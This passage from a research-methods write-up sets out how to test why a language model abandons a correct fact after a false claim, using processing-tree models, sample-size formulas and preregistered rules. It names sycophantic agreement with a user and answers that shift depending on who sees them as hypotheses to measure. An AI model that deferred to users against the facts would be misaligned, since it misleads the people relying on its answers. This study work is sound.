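| Access intact, claim only repeated | 340 | 40 |
| Original answer kept | 600 | 600 |

A tree is identifiable if only one set of probabilities can produce the results. This tree is not identifiable from the original test alone, because an error rate of 40% fits *i* = 40% and *y* = 0, *i* = 0 and *y* = 40%, and every mixture in between. Adding the modified test and the second detail determines the values, but with three results and three unknowns, no result is left to test the tree itself.

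The opposition instruction provides a check. If the instruction doesn't lift the block, the model should give a wrong answer for every inaccessible fact, so its error rate should be twice that on the modified test. Both invented models match this prediction, with error rates of 2% and 20%. If Model B had given only 5% wrong answers, the tree would need an extra step in which the instruction lifts some blocks. Estimating that step would require the opposition result, which could then no longer serve as a check.

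The 1/2 for guessing is also an assumption. A model that has lost a fact might still pick the original item more often because it sounds more like a capital. If it does so 70% of the time, an error rate of 10% means that 33% of the facts are inaccessible, not 20%. The guessing rate can be roughly estimated by testing the same kind of pair on facts the model can't state when asked an open question.

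Processing trees need tailoring to each experiment, as *Tutorial on Multinomial Processing Tree Modeling* (Schmidt, Erdfelder and Heck, 2022) explains. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) used one to study how well people remember which ideas were their own and which came from an AI, but no study appears to have fitted one to a language model's answers. Pooling the data can also cause problems. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) worked out when a tree that holds for each person also holds for a group. With a language model, the data are pooled across facts instead of people. The estimates above can safely be read as shares of the 1,000 facts, but a 20% share of blocked facts could mean that the claim blocks half of the loosely held ones and hardly any of the others. The researcher should therefore also fit the tree separately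 to facts with different initial leads.

### How many facts to test

In a human experiment with a separate group for each condition, detecting a drop from 75% to 70% on the modified test would take about 1,250 independent answers per condition. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real drop and 5% chance of a false alarm.

A model needs far fewer because it answers the same questions in both conditions. The number is approximately

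facts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *d* is the net loss and *D* is the share of facts on which the two conditions give different results, in either direction. Suppose the model goes from right to wrong on 6% of the facts and from wrong to right on 1%. Then *d* is 0.05, *D* is 0.07, and the researcher needs about 212 facts. If the answers are less stable, with 15% getting worse and 10% getting better, the net loss is the same but the number rises to about 776. Careful screening in step 1 therefore saves a lot of testing.

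Five wordings of one question still count as one fact. Questions about 200 capital cities may provide less evidence than 200 unrelated facts, because a model may treat them all alike, so the questions should cover many subjects. If the researcher sorts the facts into five groups by initial lead, detecting a 5-point loss in each group would take about 1,060 facts in the more stable case.

Ruling out a large loss also takes enough data. If the two conditions differ on 2% of 500 facts, equally often in each direction, the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 points, which excludes a 5-point loss. With 50 facts, the interval would be about three times as wide, too wide to rule out most losses smaller than 5 points.

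### What would count against each explanation

The researcher should write down the following rules before seeing any results. In these rules, "as much" means that the 95% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

- Lost or blocked access: the interval for the loss on the modified test stays below 5 points, and under the opposition instruction the model answers the open question correctly as often as in the control condition.
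- Revised judgment: a randomly picked answer influences the model as much as the same answer from a reliable source, or the second detail keeps fitting the original fact although the model passes the "Suppose" check.
- Agreement with the speaker: a user's bare wish for the false answer has no effect, and the claim has as much influence when it comes from a document that the user disputes.
- Role or instruction: the claim has as much influence when it comes from a reference work and nothing in the context gives the model a character or tells it how to answer.

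The list omits an unchanged result on the audience test because a habit of agreeing would also produce it, and omits the probe because the meaning of its result depends on its training examples. Either result can support a conclusion based on the other tests but should not overturn it.

The rules apply to groups of facts, because a model can fail for different reasons on different questions, as Model B does. The results for some facts may fit none of the five explanations. For example, a model might choose Canberra over Darwin, give the right lake, and still say "Sydney" after a retraction when only a grader will see the answer. The researcher should count such cases separately instead of assigning them to the explanation that fits best.
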